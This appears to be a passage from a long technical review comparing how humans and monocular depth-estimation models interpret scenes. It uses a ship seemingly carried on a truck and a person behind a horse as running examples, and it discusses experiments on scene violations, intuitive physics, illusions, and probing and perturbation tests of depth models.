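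Those pairs compare impossible events with ordinary ones. *Not Quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, comparing impossible events with possible but strange ones. Under some conditions, every model tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than from an explorer. Brakes are more closely associated with cars than explorers are, and this association seems to have outweighed the impossibility. Ships and trucks are also closely associated, through harbours and cargo, so a vision model that relied on similar associations could rate an impossible scene containing both as more probable than a possible but strange one.

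Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, then examined the internal activity of language models instead of the probabilities they assign to sentences. They found directions in that activity that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical events more reliably than the earlier results had suggested. All of these experiments used text and models that are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current depth models. They do suggest that a network's output may not reflect everything it has learned. A vision model might likewise represent that a ship is too large for a truck and still put the two at the same distance, if nothing in its training made the depth output depend on that information.

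## What people know about scenes, from experiments on human vision

Few people have seen a photograph in which someone seems to grow out of a horse, but nearly everyone would reject the idea that it showed a centaur. They can draw on their knowledge of physics, biology, and what people usually do with horses, ships and trucks. In laboratory experiments, some of this knowledge affects vision within a fraction of a second, but it doesn't always lead to the right answer.

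### Knowledge that rules out the centaur and the ship

Weight is the clearest reason a truck can't carry a full-size container ship. A 200 m container ship weighs roughly 10,000 tonnes empty, while a loaded truck on a European road usually weighs at most 40 tonnes. A 10 m copy built the same way would be 20 times smaller in every dimension, so it would weigh 20³ = 8,000 times less, about 1.25 tonnes, and an ordinary flatbed could carry it. Viewers can notice the problem without this arithmetic, but they have to recognise the object as a ship and know roughly how large ships are.

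Viewers know that heavy objects need support from something strong enough to hold them, and that two solid objects can't occupy the same space. If a depth map puts the torso of a person standing behind a horse at the same distance as the horse's spine, the person's legs would have to be inside the horse. Viewers also understand occlusion, so when a torso stops at the line of a horse's back, they assume the rest of the person is behind the horse. They might see the person's feet below the horse's belly.

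Anatomy rules out the centaur more directly, because mammals have at most four limbs and a centaur has six. Familiar size also helps. Many riding horses are about 1.6 m high at the shoulder, so little more than the top of the head is visible when a person 1.75 m tall stands behind one. If much of the torso is visible, the animal must be a pony or the person must be standing on something. People who know stables would think of a mounting block, the step riders use to get on.

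Other facts about how people handle and ride horses make the true scene seem ordinary. Handlers usually lead a horse from its left side, walking beside its head or shoulder. A handler's upper body can therefore appear close to the base of the horse's neck when viewed from the horse's right. A rider would normally have a saddle and reins.

Roads run beside the water in the harbour partly because trucks collect cargo there, so a truck and a ship in the same view need no special explanation. The 10 m boat is physically possible, but knowledge of haulage provides evidence against it. A boat of that length is often wider than a normal truck, so it may travel with warning signs and an escort vehicle. It usually sits in a cradle, held down by straps. A strap 5 cm wide would span only half a pixel at the truck's distance, but a cradle should be visible, so its absence would be evidence against the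 boat.

Such knowledge has exceptions. Shipyards move whole ships over land on rows of low trailers with hundreds of wheels, so a rule that ships never travel on wheels would be wrong. A narrower rule, that one ordinary truck can't carry a 200 m ship, would be correct.

People acquire some of this knowledge very early, and some of it, such as knowledge of stables and haulage, later or not at all. According to *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, infants already expect objects to be solid, continuous and subject to gravity. *When it all falls down* adds that people's physical description of a scene includes whether touching objects are attached or free to move, which distinguishes a centaur from a person and a horse.

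### Fire hydrants in the wrong place

Irving Biederman's five conditions for a well-formed scene cover part of this inventory. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested them with 247 scenes made by laying drawings of 42 objects over 17 backgrounds. Some objects were in normal places, and others broke one, two or three of the conditions. Two judges rated how obvious the violations were, at about 9 out of 10.

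In the first experiment, 96 students read the name of an object, looked at a fixation point for half a second and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to another part of it. A dot then marked where one of the objects had been, and they said whether that object was the one named. When the dot marked the named object, students missed it 24.9% of the time if it was in a normal position and 45.0% of the time if it broke any condition. When they did detect a misplaced object, they took 31 milliseconds longer on average.

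Because a student could reduce misses simply by saying "yes" more often, Biederman and colleagues also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A hit rate of 75% with 16% false alarms, close to the results for normally placed objects, gives about 1.7. Sensitivity fell from 1.62 with no violation to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. The table gives the values for single violations after corrections for the object's size in the image, its distance from the fixation point and how well nearby lines camouflaged it. The corrected value for normal objects is 1.70.

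| Condition | Example of a violation | d′ | Does a 200 m ship on a truck break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A fire hydrant floats in the air | 1.24 | No, the hull seems to rest on the deck |
| Interposition | A building shows through the hydrant | 1.77 | No |
| Probability | The hydrant is in a kitchen | 1.42 | No, ships belong in harbours |
| Position | The hydrant is on top of a mailbox | 1.05 | Yes, ships belong in the water |
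| Size | The hydrant is larger than a building | 0.61 | Yes, the ship is as short as the truck |

None of the five conditions covers the main objection to the ship, which is its weight. Support requires only that an object rest on a surface, however weak that surface is. The conditions also mostly don't cover the centaur, because they apply to arrangements of well-formed objects and a centaur is a badly formed one. It would violate Probability in any real setting, but none of the conditions concerns its extra limbs. If the segmentation keeps the person and the horse separate while the depth map puts both in the same place, the closest match is a violation of Interposition, which was the only violation that didn't make objects harder to detect.

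Size violations impaired recognition the most. A viewer who first took the distant hull to be on the truck would therefore see an object of the wrong size for a ship. That viewer might be less likely to recognise it as a ship, and "boat" would then seem a reasonable label.

In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear, and decided whether anything was wrong with its placement. They caught 88% of the violations after the same 150-millisecond glance, with 10.3% false alarms, although they missed Interposition violations much more often than the others. They also detected a floating hydrant faster in a kitchen than in a street. This is evidence against a fixed sequence in which people first work out surfaces and support, then identify the objects, and only then consider whether they belong together. If people always checked support first,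 the setting would not affect how fast they detected the floating hydrant.

The misplaced objects didn't make other objects in the scene harder to detect. Biederman and colleagues conclude that viewers had formed a correct general impression of the setting, which made the unusual object harder to detect or at least didn't help. The knowledge that helps people reject a false interpretation may also make them miss a real hydrant in a strange place.

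Guessing could explain some of these results. A student who saw only a blurred shape might say "no" because a hydrant seemed unlikely there. Biederman and colleagues reply that such guesses should have reduced false alarms for misplaced objects, but these rose by 2.7 percentage points. However, students made fewer false alarms when the named object was improbable in the scene, and the researchers accept that guessing may explain this.

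Later work also finds that arrangement matters. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, report that people recognise objects faster and more accurately when the objects are in proper spatial relations. Hafri and Firestone, in *The Perception of Relations*, review evidence that the visual system computes relations between things automatically, just as it computes colour and shape. But noticing an odd arrangement is not enough to interpret the harbour photograph, because nothing in the real scene is out of place. A viewer who notices that a ship looks the wrong size next to a truck still has to work out that the ship is far away.

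### Judging what would fall

People can also judge whether a support would hold. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that they do so by running a rough physical simulation in their heads. The computer version of their theory starts with the position, shape and mass of every object. It shifts the positions slightly at random, to represent uncertain vision, and may add a small push. A physics program then calculates what happens next. After repeating this several times, the model averages the results:

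predicted fall = (1/N) × Σₖ (share of blocks that fall in run k)

where N is the number of runs. If 8, 0, 7, 9 and 6 of a tower's 10 blocks fall in five runs, the answer is 60%.

Thirteen people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each of 60 towers would fall. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's predictions, but only 0.64 with those of an exact simulation that had no uncertainty. Their answers agreed with the exact simulation 66% of the time. One tower was stable, but almost any small change would topple it, and people rated it among the least stable. People's knowledge of physics can therefore lead them to reject a scene that is physically possible.

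Another experiment tested the effect of weight more directly. Colours indicated which blocks were ten times as heavy as the others, and the same arrangement appeared with different blocks heavy. People changed their predictions accordingly. The correlation between their predictions and the model's was 0.80 when the model included mass and 0.63 when it did not.

The model's input is already a three-dimensional scene, so it takes the most difficult part of the harbour problem as given. If an observer wrongly perceives a 10 m boat on a truck, simulation will correctly predict that the boat stays there. The physics program also treats objects as rigid, so a 10,000-tonne ship could stay balanced on a truck without breaking it. To reject that scene, a simulation would have to include the truck's strength, or the observer would have to know a simple rule about loads.

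Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, argue that simulation makes up at most a small part of people's physical reasoning. In one of their examples, someone cuts the string of a swinging pendulum. People who draw the path of the falling weight often get even its general shape wrong, but they do much better at placing a bucket to catch it. If they relied on one accurate simulator, it should help with both tasks. A defender of the simulation theory could answer that drawing relies on a different, more deliberate kind of reasoning, but then simulation would explain fewer of people's judgements.

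Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues tested the theory with similar towers in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019). They showed 100 people a standing tower, which stayed on the screen, and four pictures of collapsed towers. Three of the pictures were impossible because, for example, a block had disappeared or changed shape. On average, people chose the right picture in 6.33 of 14 trials, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing, and only 3 of the 100 made no mistakes. When the wrong pictures contained a block of the wrong shape, people did no better than guessing.

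A simulation has to keep track of every block, so these results count against the theory, but they don't rule it out, because people might run a simulation without access to its details. When Ludwin-Peery and colleagues asked people about their strategies, 50 described rules or shortcuts, 19 described simulation or visualisation, and 20 described both. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also combines simulation with shortcuts. Battaglia and colleagues themselves allow for shortcuts when simulation would take too long or require too much precision.

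Somebody could judge the ship by imagining the truck collapsing, but a shortcut would give the same answer, such as remembering that trucks carry loads of roughly their own size or knowing that ships belong in the water. Davis and Marcus make this point about the pendulum, where a simulation and a formula predict the same landing place, so people's accuracy can't show which they use.

Response times can help show how people reach a judgement. Davis and Marcus describe an experiment in which people judged whether marks on two gears would meet. Visualising the gears should take longer the further they have to turn, while comparing distances along the rims should not, and the response times largely fitted this prediction. Changing one fact at a time also helps, as it did with the heavy blocks. Telling viewers that a boat-shaped load is solid steel should change the answers of those who think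 about weight, but not the answers of those who rely on what trucks usually carry.

### How people are fooled

The Ames room makes people misjudge depth. A viewer looks through a peephole with one eye into what looks like an ordinary rectangular room. One far corner is much further away than the other, and the floor, ceiling and windows are distorted to hide this. If the corners are 3 m and 6 m away and two adults of the same height stand in them, the further adult's image is half as tall. Because the corners seem equally distant, that person looks like a child or a very short adult. If the two swap places, one seems to grow and the other to shrink. Viewers know that adults don't change size as they cross a room, but the room still looks rectangular to them. Judging a distant ship to be nearer than it is can likewise make it look like a small boat.

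In the hollow-face illusion, the inside of a mask looks like a normal face with its nose pointing towards the viewer. When the viewer walks past, the face seems to turn and follow. In Bayesian terms, the prior that faces bulge outwards outweighs the evidence that this one is hollow.

Knowing how these illusions work usually doesn't remove them. A person can see an adult shrinking and still correctly say that the room must be a trick. People may therefore reject an impossible scene by judging their visual impression, while the impression itself stays wrong. A machine's depth map is more like the impression than the judgement, so a fair comparison with a person's judgement would need a system with a further step that could reject the map.

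Accidental alignments in photographs can fool people too. Tourists pose so that they seem to hold up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and in crowded group photographs a leg can seem to belong to the wrong person. Collections of such pictures show that people make both depth and grouping errors, but not how often, because people choose and share these pictures for being misleading.

There is little evidence on how viewers recover from a wrong first impression. Biederman and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Bruner and Potter in which pictures gradually came into focus. People needed a clearer image to identify pictures that began extremely blurred than pictures that began moderately blurred. One explanation is that people form a wrong idea early, build on it and then need stronger evidence to abandon it. If so, a viewer who first sees a boat as being on a truck may need more evidence that the two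 are at different distances than a viewer who hasn't yet formed an opinion.

Eye movements are an indirect measure of such revisions, because people may look longer at an object for other reasons. In a 1979 study by Friedman, people's first looks at improbable objects lasted 650 milliseconds on average, 350 longer than at likely ones. Biederman and colleagues, who cite the study, attribute most of this extra time to interest in an object that people had already identified. A more direct experiment would show accidental alignments for different lengths of time and ask which object was nearer. If viewers tended to answer wrongly after 150 milliseconds and correctly after two seconds, the results would at least show that they had revised their interpretation and roughly how long it took.

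### Whether perception needs stored knowledge

In books from 1966 and 1979, the psychologist James Gibson argued that the light reaching an observer, especially a moving one, contains enough information to specify the layout of the surroundings. For example, the texture of the ground becomes finer with distance, and nearer surfaces cover and uncover further ones as the observer moves. Gibson held that people pick up this information directly and do not need stored knowledge to infer the scene or repair poor visual information.

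The harbour example partly supports Gibson. Moving the camera sideways would separate the truck from the ship without any knowledge of what ships weigh. The rule that compares an object's height with the horizon also works without a label for the object. The Ames room fools people largely because the peephole prevents them from moving or using both eyes, and a defender of Gibson can fairly say that people rarely face those restrictions in ordinary life.

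However, people interpret still photographs very well, even though a photograph removes most of this information. Biederman and colleagues make this argument against Gibson, since their participants understood static drawings after a single glance. The hollow-face illusion is also difficult for Gibson's account to explain because it often persists during movement, and viewers see a turning face instead of discovering that the mask is hollow.

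Part of the dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Texture indicates distance only if the ground is fairly uniform, and the horizon rule works only if the ground is flat. Gibson would say that perception is tuned to such regularities, while a Bayesian would call them priors. But Gibson's tuning can't account for the hydrant in the kitchen, because people must have learned that hydrants belong in streets. Gibson may well be right about much of what people see as they move around, but that wouldn't help a depth model that gets a single photograph.

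### How people and depth models err on ordinary scenes

People's estimates of distance in ordinary photographs contain systematic errors, so researchers can test whether depth models make the same ones. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared people with 69 depth models on 652 driving scenes from the KITTI dataset and 654 indoor scenes from NYU Depth V2. Online participants estimated the distance from the camera to 16 chosen points in each image, four at a time. After screening, 1,547 people remained for the driving scenes and 1,483 for the indoor ones, which gave roughly 18 or 19 estimates per point.

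Two sets of estimates can agree simply because both are close to the truth. To compare only the errors, Kubota and Fukiage first fitted the best scale and shift for each image and then calculated a partial correlation. If H stands for the human estimates, M for the model's and D for the true distances, this is

r(H, M given D) = (r_HM − r_HD × r_MD) / √[(1 − r_HD²)(1 − r_MD²)]

where r_HM is the ordinary correlation between H and M, and so on. Suppose that people correlate 0.90 with the truth, a model correlates 0.95 with the truth, and they correlate 0.90 with each other. The agreement looks close, but the partial correlation is only 0.33.

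Kubota and Fukiage divided the participants at random into two groups and averaged each group's estimates. The two groups' errors had a partial correlation of 0.940 for driving scenes and 0.960 for indoor scenes, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. Two individuals would agree less, because these figures are for averages and the screening removed people who disagreed strongly with the rest. Most models showed some similarity to people, but all were clearly less similar to people than the two human groups were to each other.

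Both people and models tended to place distant parts of a scene too close. The more human-like models also shared some of people's errors on upright objects. People also tended to judge the lower parts of an image as nearer than they are, but models reproduced this error less consistently.

On both datasets, models of intermediate accuracy were the most human-like, while the most accurate models made errors that resembled one another's more than people's. A model could therefore become more accurate on ordinary scenes without learning to use the knowledge that people use. Human-likeness also wasn't a stable property of a model, since scores on the two datasets had a correlation of only 0.28.

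For the ship, an error in depth order matters more than an error in metres. A person who judged its distance as 600 m instead of 2,000 m would underestimate its length, at 60 m, but would still place it well behind the truck. Kubota and Fukiage's test would rarely detect a model's error in the ship's depth, because at least one of its 16 random points would land on an object covering 0.2% of the image in only about 3% of photographs. The points were also at least 5 pixels from the boundaries between regions, where the step in depth between a person and a horse would appear.

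Trescakova, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Depth estimation in real-world scenes*, showed people outdoor images for between 17 and 267 milliseconds and asked which of two marked points was further away. Participants consistently favoured the higher point. They were also more accurate than the deep networks in the study, especially when height in the image was no help and when they had longer to look. So people seem to use information besides height, though the study doesn't establish whether this includes knowledge of what the objects are.

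In both example photographs, the preference for seeing higher points as further away gives the right depth order, because the ship appears above the truck and the torso above the horse's back. A viewer could get this order without knowing anything about ships or anatomy. But the same preference would make a real boat seem further away than the truck carrying it.

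## Controlled experiments on depth models

Researchers can study how a depth model estimates depth by changing one feature of an image, such as the size of an object, and measuring how the depth map changes. A benchmark score gives little information about this process. In the harbour photograph, the most important features are the ship's apparent size, its height in the picture and the edge between the hull and the deck.

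### Position in the image and apparent size

In an early experiment of this kind, van Dijk and de Croon (*How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, 2019) found that an object's apparent size had no effect on the depth estimated by MonoDepth, a network trained on stereo pairs of street scenes. The conference version of the paper added three more networks trained in other ways. All four are much older than the leading depth models of 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still good.

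There are two simple ways to work out how far away a car is from one image. The pinhole equation gives the distance if the car's real size is known. The alternative is the ground-contact rule, which uses the point where the car touches the road:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

For the truck in the harbour, this gives 1,000 × 1.5 / 15 = 100 m. The rule works for objects of any size, but it requires flat ground, a known camera height and a known horizon.

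In ordinary photographs, an object's size and vertical position indicate the same distance. If a car moves three times as far away, it shrinks to a third of its size in the image, and its wheels end up a third as far below the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon broke this link by cutting out objects (mostly cars) from KITTI images and pasting them into free spaces in other images. In one set of pictures, size and position changed together, as they would with real distance. In a second set only the position changed, and in a third only the size. The simulated distance rose from 1 to 3 times the original in steps of 0.1. For each picture, they averaged the estimated depth over a flat part of the car's front or rear.

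When both position and size changed, three of the four networks followed the distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still followed it roughly. When only the size changed, none of the depth estimates changed, even for a car at a third of its original size.

Those estimates were geometrically possible, because a small model car in the same place would produce the same picture. But a car that small would look very odd to a person on a motorway. The networks' output didn't depend on the usual size of cars. Knowledge of the same kind rules out a container ship 10 m long. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the training images may have varied too little, or that convolutional networks may handle changes of position better than changes of scale. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

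Van Dijk and de Croon also cropped the images at different heights to imitate tilting the camera by 2 or 3 degrees. In all four networks, the horizon implied by the depth map moved less than the real one. For MonoDepth, it moved 0.71 pixels for each pixel of real movement. Suppose the harbour camera tilts upwards, so that the scene moves 10 pixels down in the image. A network with this flaw would place the horizon 2.9 pixels too high, and the ground-contact rule would put the truck at 84 m instead of 100 m. The error is greater for distant objects like the ship, and a point on the water 2,000 m away would come out at 411 m.

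When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, both vanished from MonoDepth's depth map, which contained only flat road where they stood. The rule doesn't depend on what an object is, so it should have worked for them as well as for a car. Converting whole images to grey raised the average relative error only from 12.4% to 13.0%, so colour wasn't the main reason. Van Dijk and de Croon also removed parts of a car. MonoDepth still detected the car when its middle was empty, but when its bottom edge was missing, only the sides remained in the depth map, as two thin objects.

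The bottom edge had to be dark and thick. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the average distance error was below 10%, relative to the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge didn't work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, and MonoDepth had apparently learned to use that shadow to find obstacles, even though an object can be an obstacle without one. When shadows were added under the fridge and the dog, both appeared in the depth map, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors.

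None of these experiments tested a contact point hidden behind another object, as it is in both example photographs, but we can calculate what the rule would give. Suppose that the harbour camera, now 2 m above the ground, photographs a pony 10 m away, with a back 1.2 m high, and a person standing 1 m behind it. The person's feet, 182 pixels below the horizon, would give the correct distance of 11 m, but the pony hides them. The lowest visible part of the person is at the line of the pony's back, 80 pixels below the horizon. If a network uses that as the contact point, the rule gives 1,000 × 2 / 80 = 25 m. If it treats the person and the pony as one object with its lowest point at the hooves, 200 pixels below the horizon, the rule gives 10 m for both. This places the person only 1 m too close, but at the same depth as the pony, which is consistent with a centaur.

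In the harbour, the lowest visible part of the hull is one pixel above the horizon, so the rule gives an impossible distance of −1,500 m. The only contact point visible below the hull is where the truck's wheels meet the road, so a network that relied on this rule might well give the ship the truck's distance of 100 m. Only tests on real networks would show whether this happens.

### Cues in the output and cues inside the network

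KITTI's flat roads and fixed camera suit the ground-contact rule, so networks trained on more varied data may use other cues. Theiner, Nommensen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Results of Depth Estimation Models with Monocular Criteria*, tested three versions of MiDaS, a family of relative-depth models trained on images from many datasets. They used 1,000 images each from KITTI, the indoor dataset NYU Depth V2, and HRWSI, a set of web photographs.

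The researchers wrote programs for four cues that people use: height in the image, linear perspective, occlusion and usual size. Each program selects 32 pairs of points in an image where its cue is present and predicts which point of each pair is nearer. The researchers then discard every pair whose true depths contradict the prediction. The remaining pairs should be easy because the cue gives the right order. A depth model that puts the points in the wrong order therefore violates the cue.

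The usual-size program is the most relevant to the ship. It takes outlines and labels from a segmentation model, and it has statistics on the real size of objects in each category. It then uses a version of the pinhole equation for areas:

real area ≈ distance² × image area / focal length²

From this it calculates the probability that one object is nearer than another. A depth map that put the hull and the truck at the same distance would count as a violation if the label were "ship" and the statistics came from large ships, but it would pass if the label were "boat".

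All three models violated the cues in some images. Theiner and colleagues present the results as graphs, without overall rates, so the results are better evidence that violations occur than of how common they are. The programs were about as accurate as the depth models or slightly less accurate, and the occlusion program did no better than guessing on KITTI. When there is no true depth to compare with, a disagreement between a program and a model could therefore come from an error in the program.

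A violation also doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn the cue. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *DepthCues* and look for cues inside the networks instead. They kept 20 vision models unchanged and trained small networks, called probes, on the models' internal features, with one task for each of six cues. In the size task, for example, the probe decides which of two objects is larger in reality. Its input is the average of the features over one object's pixels minus the average over the other's. If such a small network succeeds, the features must contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

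The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images. Depth Anything V2 is a depth model that builds on DINOv2.

| Task for the probe | CLIP | MiDaS | DINOv2 | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the horizon | 27.6 | 71.0 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Match a shadow to its object | 62.5 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
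| Decide whether something hides part of an object | 58.4 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Find the vanishing point of parallel lines | 58.4 | 84.9 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| Decide which object is larger in reality | 68.4 | 77.7 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Decide which patch of a textured surface is nearer | 66.7 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 90.0 |

Guessing would give 50% on the four yes-or-no tasks, and the researchers scored about 95% on a sample of all six tasks. Depth Anything V2 scored highest overall. It scored nearly 10 points more than DINOv2 on texture, but the two were level on real size. This suggests that training for depth may have added little information about how large things are, though the two models also differ in other ways.

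Even the best models made some surprising mistakes about size. In one image, probes on all five leading models judged a car to be larger than a van. The size task used only street and indoor scenes, so it didn't test ships. Still, features that separate large objects from small ones in 83.5% of pairs may well be enough to identify a ship as larger than a truck.

A probe is a new network that learns to extract that information, so its success doesn't establish that the depth output depends on it. Danier and colleagues found that models with better cue scores also tended to estimate depth better. This fits the idea that the models use the cues, but more capable models might be better at both. When they trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks and combined the new features with the original ones, the share of indoor pixels with accurate depth rose only from 87.8% to 88.5%.

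Vision-language models can contain depth information that has too little influence on their answers. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven of these models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In some rendered scenes, the more distant object looked larger or was lower in the picture, both of which normally suggest that an object is near. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94.4% of scenes when the cues agreed with the true depth, 50.2% when size was misleading and 42.8% when height in the picture was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when height was misleading.

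But a probe on Qwen's features for the two objects gave the correct order in 99.0% of the scenes with misleading height. Zou and Marttinen then strengthened this depth signal inside the network, without supplying the correct answer, and Qwen's accuracy in those scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same change helped some other models much less, and it made the two Gemma models worse on real photographs.

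Relying on height in the picture is reasonable for ordinary images. In the real photographs that Zou and Marttinen examined, the lower of two objects was nearer 76.3% of the time when their heights clearly differed, and the larger was nearer 58.1% of the time when their apparent sizes clearly differed. The models did better on real photographs with misleading cues than on the rendered scenes, partly because the conflicts in the photographs were less extreme. These models answer in words and don't produce depth maps, so the results apply to depth models only by analogy, but they show that a network can contain the right depth order and still output the wrong one.

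### Changing one thing in a rendered scene

Pasting a car into a photograph can leave unnatural edges, and the true depth is often unknown. Computer-generated scenes avoid both problems. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program that generates detailed 3D scenes. They started with 38 scenes, each containing a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and altered them in 12 ways, such as changing the lighting, materials or camera. They tested nine depth models on the resulting 13,693 versions.

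Lighting had little effect, even when it produced strong shadows. Rotating the camera about its line of sight caused the largest average error on the object, at 2.06%, compared with 1.72% for changes of lighting. The rotated images contained the same visual information, yet some depth maps became badly distorted. In one, Depth Pro put the middle of a fish nearest to the camera, although its head was closer. Performance varied most when the researchers changed the focal length and moved the camera to keep the object about the same size in the picture. This difficulty isn't surprising, given the ambiguity in the pinhole equation.

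For the occlusion test, Nugent and colleagues put a cage of bars around the object, hiding 10% to 40% of it. The average error was 1.97%, the second highest of the main tests. In one example, Depth Anything V2 got the shape of a chair right when there were few bars, but with many bars it estimated that the seat was nearly vertical. The seat joins the chair's front legs, so a nearly vertical seat doesn't fit the rest of the chair. Many models also produced intermediate depths at the edges of objects, which put points in empty space between an object and its background. Averaging over two possible distances would produce this error.

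The best models handled unusual scenes, such as a chair under water, fairly well, but did proportionally worse on objects with strange shapes. When the researchers added a bump to the top of a desk, Depth Pro reproduced it at slightly the wrong scale, while UniDepthV2 predicted a flat top. Flat desks are far more common, so a strong prior would explain UniDepthV2's prediction, although people could see the bump. Depth Pro had the lowest average error of the nine models, at 1.24%, but UniDepthV2 was the most stable.

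These percentages look small partly because the researchers fitted the best scale and shift to the depths of the object alone before measuring the error. This is a fair way to test whether a model gets an object's shape right, but it removes most errors about where the object is. If a model placed the whole ship 1,900 m too near but got the shape of the hull right, the fitted shift would cancel the mistake and the error would be close to zero.

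The same problem affects the test of object size. Nugent and colleagues enlarged an object relative to the room and moved the camera so that the object covered exactly the same pixels. The models were very stable under this change. But the fit also removes the change in the object's distance, so the result doesn't show whether the models used the object's size to judge its distance.

### Edges in the wrong place

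A depth model has to use some edges and disregard others. The outline of a chair usually marks a jump in depth, while the edge of a shadow on a carpet doesn't. *Geometric Collapse* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether depth models disregard edges that have no plausible physical cause.

The experiment altered all 1,449 labelled photographs in NYU Depth V2. A standard edge detector found the edges in each photograph, and a program kept the 15 largest connected pieces. It rotated each piece by a random angle of up to 60° in either direction, moved it by up to a quarter of the image's width and height, and drew it over the photograph as a thick dark line. The settings imply that the lines were about 11 pixels wide, and together they covered about 36% of the image.

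Zhang and colleagues call these lines scrambled edges. They argue that the lines conflict with three physical regularities: depth changes smoothly across a single surface, shadows and shading need a source of light, and the places where edges meet indicate which surface is in front. As a check, they measured what share of edge pixels lay on a clear change in true depth. The share was 21% for scrambled edges and still only 38% for the original edges.

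Almost any damage to a photograph will alter the depth map, so the researchers also added fine-grained noise with the same overall strength as the lines. Strength here means the root mean square of the changes in brightness over the whole image. They then calculated

collapse ratio = change in depth map with scrambled edges / change in depth map with matched noise

where the change is the root mean square difference from the model's own depth map for the clean photograph. A ratio of 1 means that the lines had the same effect as the noise. The researchers also tried parts of the alteration separately, with these results:

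| Alteration | MiDaS v2.1 | MiDaS DPT | Depth Anything | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only within the area of the lines | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Noise along the original edges | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
| Original edges darkened in place | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.95 |
| Edges moved and darkened | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.15 |
| Edges rotated and darkened | 1.86 | 2.22 | 1.99 | 3.18 |
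| Edges moved, rotated and darkened | 1.88 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 3.20 |

For all four models, edges in the wrong place had a larger effect than edges darkened in place. This is the study's best evidence that an edge's position matters as well as its darkness. The effect also occurred in 6,852 driving images from KITTI, where the ratios ranged from 1.21 to 2.48.

Generative depth models were less sensitive. On the indoor photographs, the ratio was 1.55 for Marigold and 1.11 for DepthFM. The study doesn't establish whether these models rely less on individual edges or whether generating a depth map in steps reduces the edges' effect.

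Depth Anything V2 has the highest ratio, mainly because noise hardly affected it. Under noise, its depth maps changed by 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.130 for the older MiDaS v2.1. Under scrambled edges, they changed by 0.225, compared with 0.244 for MiDaS. Zhang and colleagues take the high ratio as a sign that large-scale training can make models more vulnerable to false edges, but the scrambled edges affected the newer model slightly less than the older one.

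The researchers also conclude that breaking the cues to occlusion does the most damage, since rotation alone produces nearly the full effect. But rotation changes more than those cues, so the experiment doesn't isolate occlusion. When a 200-pixel line turns by 60° about its centre, each end moves 100 pixels, and much of the line lands on surfaces where there was no edge. Moving a line without rotating it also does this, and for Depth Anything V2 the ratios for the two changes are almost identical.

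The lines also changed MiDaS DPT's depth estimates in parts of the image they didn't cover. The researchers replaced every pixel under the lines in the altered depth map with its value from the clean one. This removed only 47% of the error, and the rest lay outside the lines. Correcting only the pixels under the lines, even if they were identified exactly, would therefore not be enough to repair the depth map.

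Part of this spread may come from the researchers' rescaling of each depth map to run from 0 to 1. If a clean map has raw values between 0.2 and 1.0, a pixel with a raw value of 0.6 becomes 0.5. If a false line elsewhere produces a value of 1.8, the same pixel becomes 0.25, although the model's raw output there hasn't changed. Measuring the spread again without rescaling would show how much of it comes from differences in the raw output.

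### Physical checks or sensitivity to lines

All the ratios measure change from a model's own earlier output, and a depth map can change without becoming less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues compared the depth maps with the measured depth, the average error fell for all four models, including from 2.19 m to 1.45 m for MiDaS v2.1 and from 4.08 m to 3.51 m for Depth Anything V2. They explain that the lines made the depth maps smoother, which can reduce the average error while destroying object boundaries.

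A separate score for boundaries supports them. It combines the share of predicted boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries that the model finds, and it fell by 46% to 67%. Some decline is inevitable, though, when dark lines hide a third of the picture. The errors in metres are also hard to trust, because errors of 2 to 4 m on clean photographs are enormous for indoor rooms. A likely reason is that the researchers fitted only a scale to the models' output, when relative depth often needs a shift as well.

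They also checked whether depth maps from successive frames of driving video agreed with each other. Scrambled edges increased the disagreement by 89% for MiDaS DPT, compared with 22% for noise. For MiDaS v2.1, noise increased it more than scrambled edges did. For Depth Anything V2, which had the highest collapse ratio, the disagreement fell by 13%.

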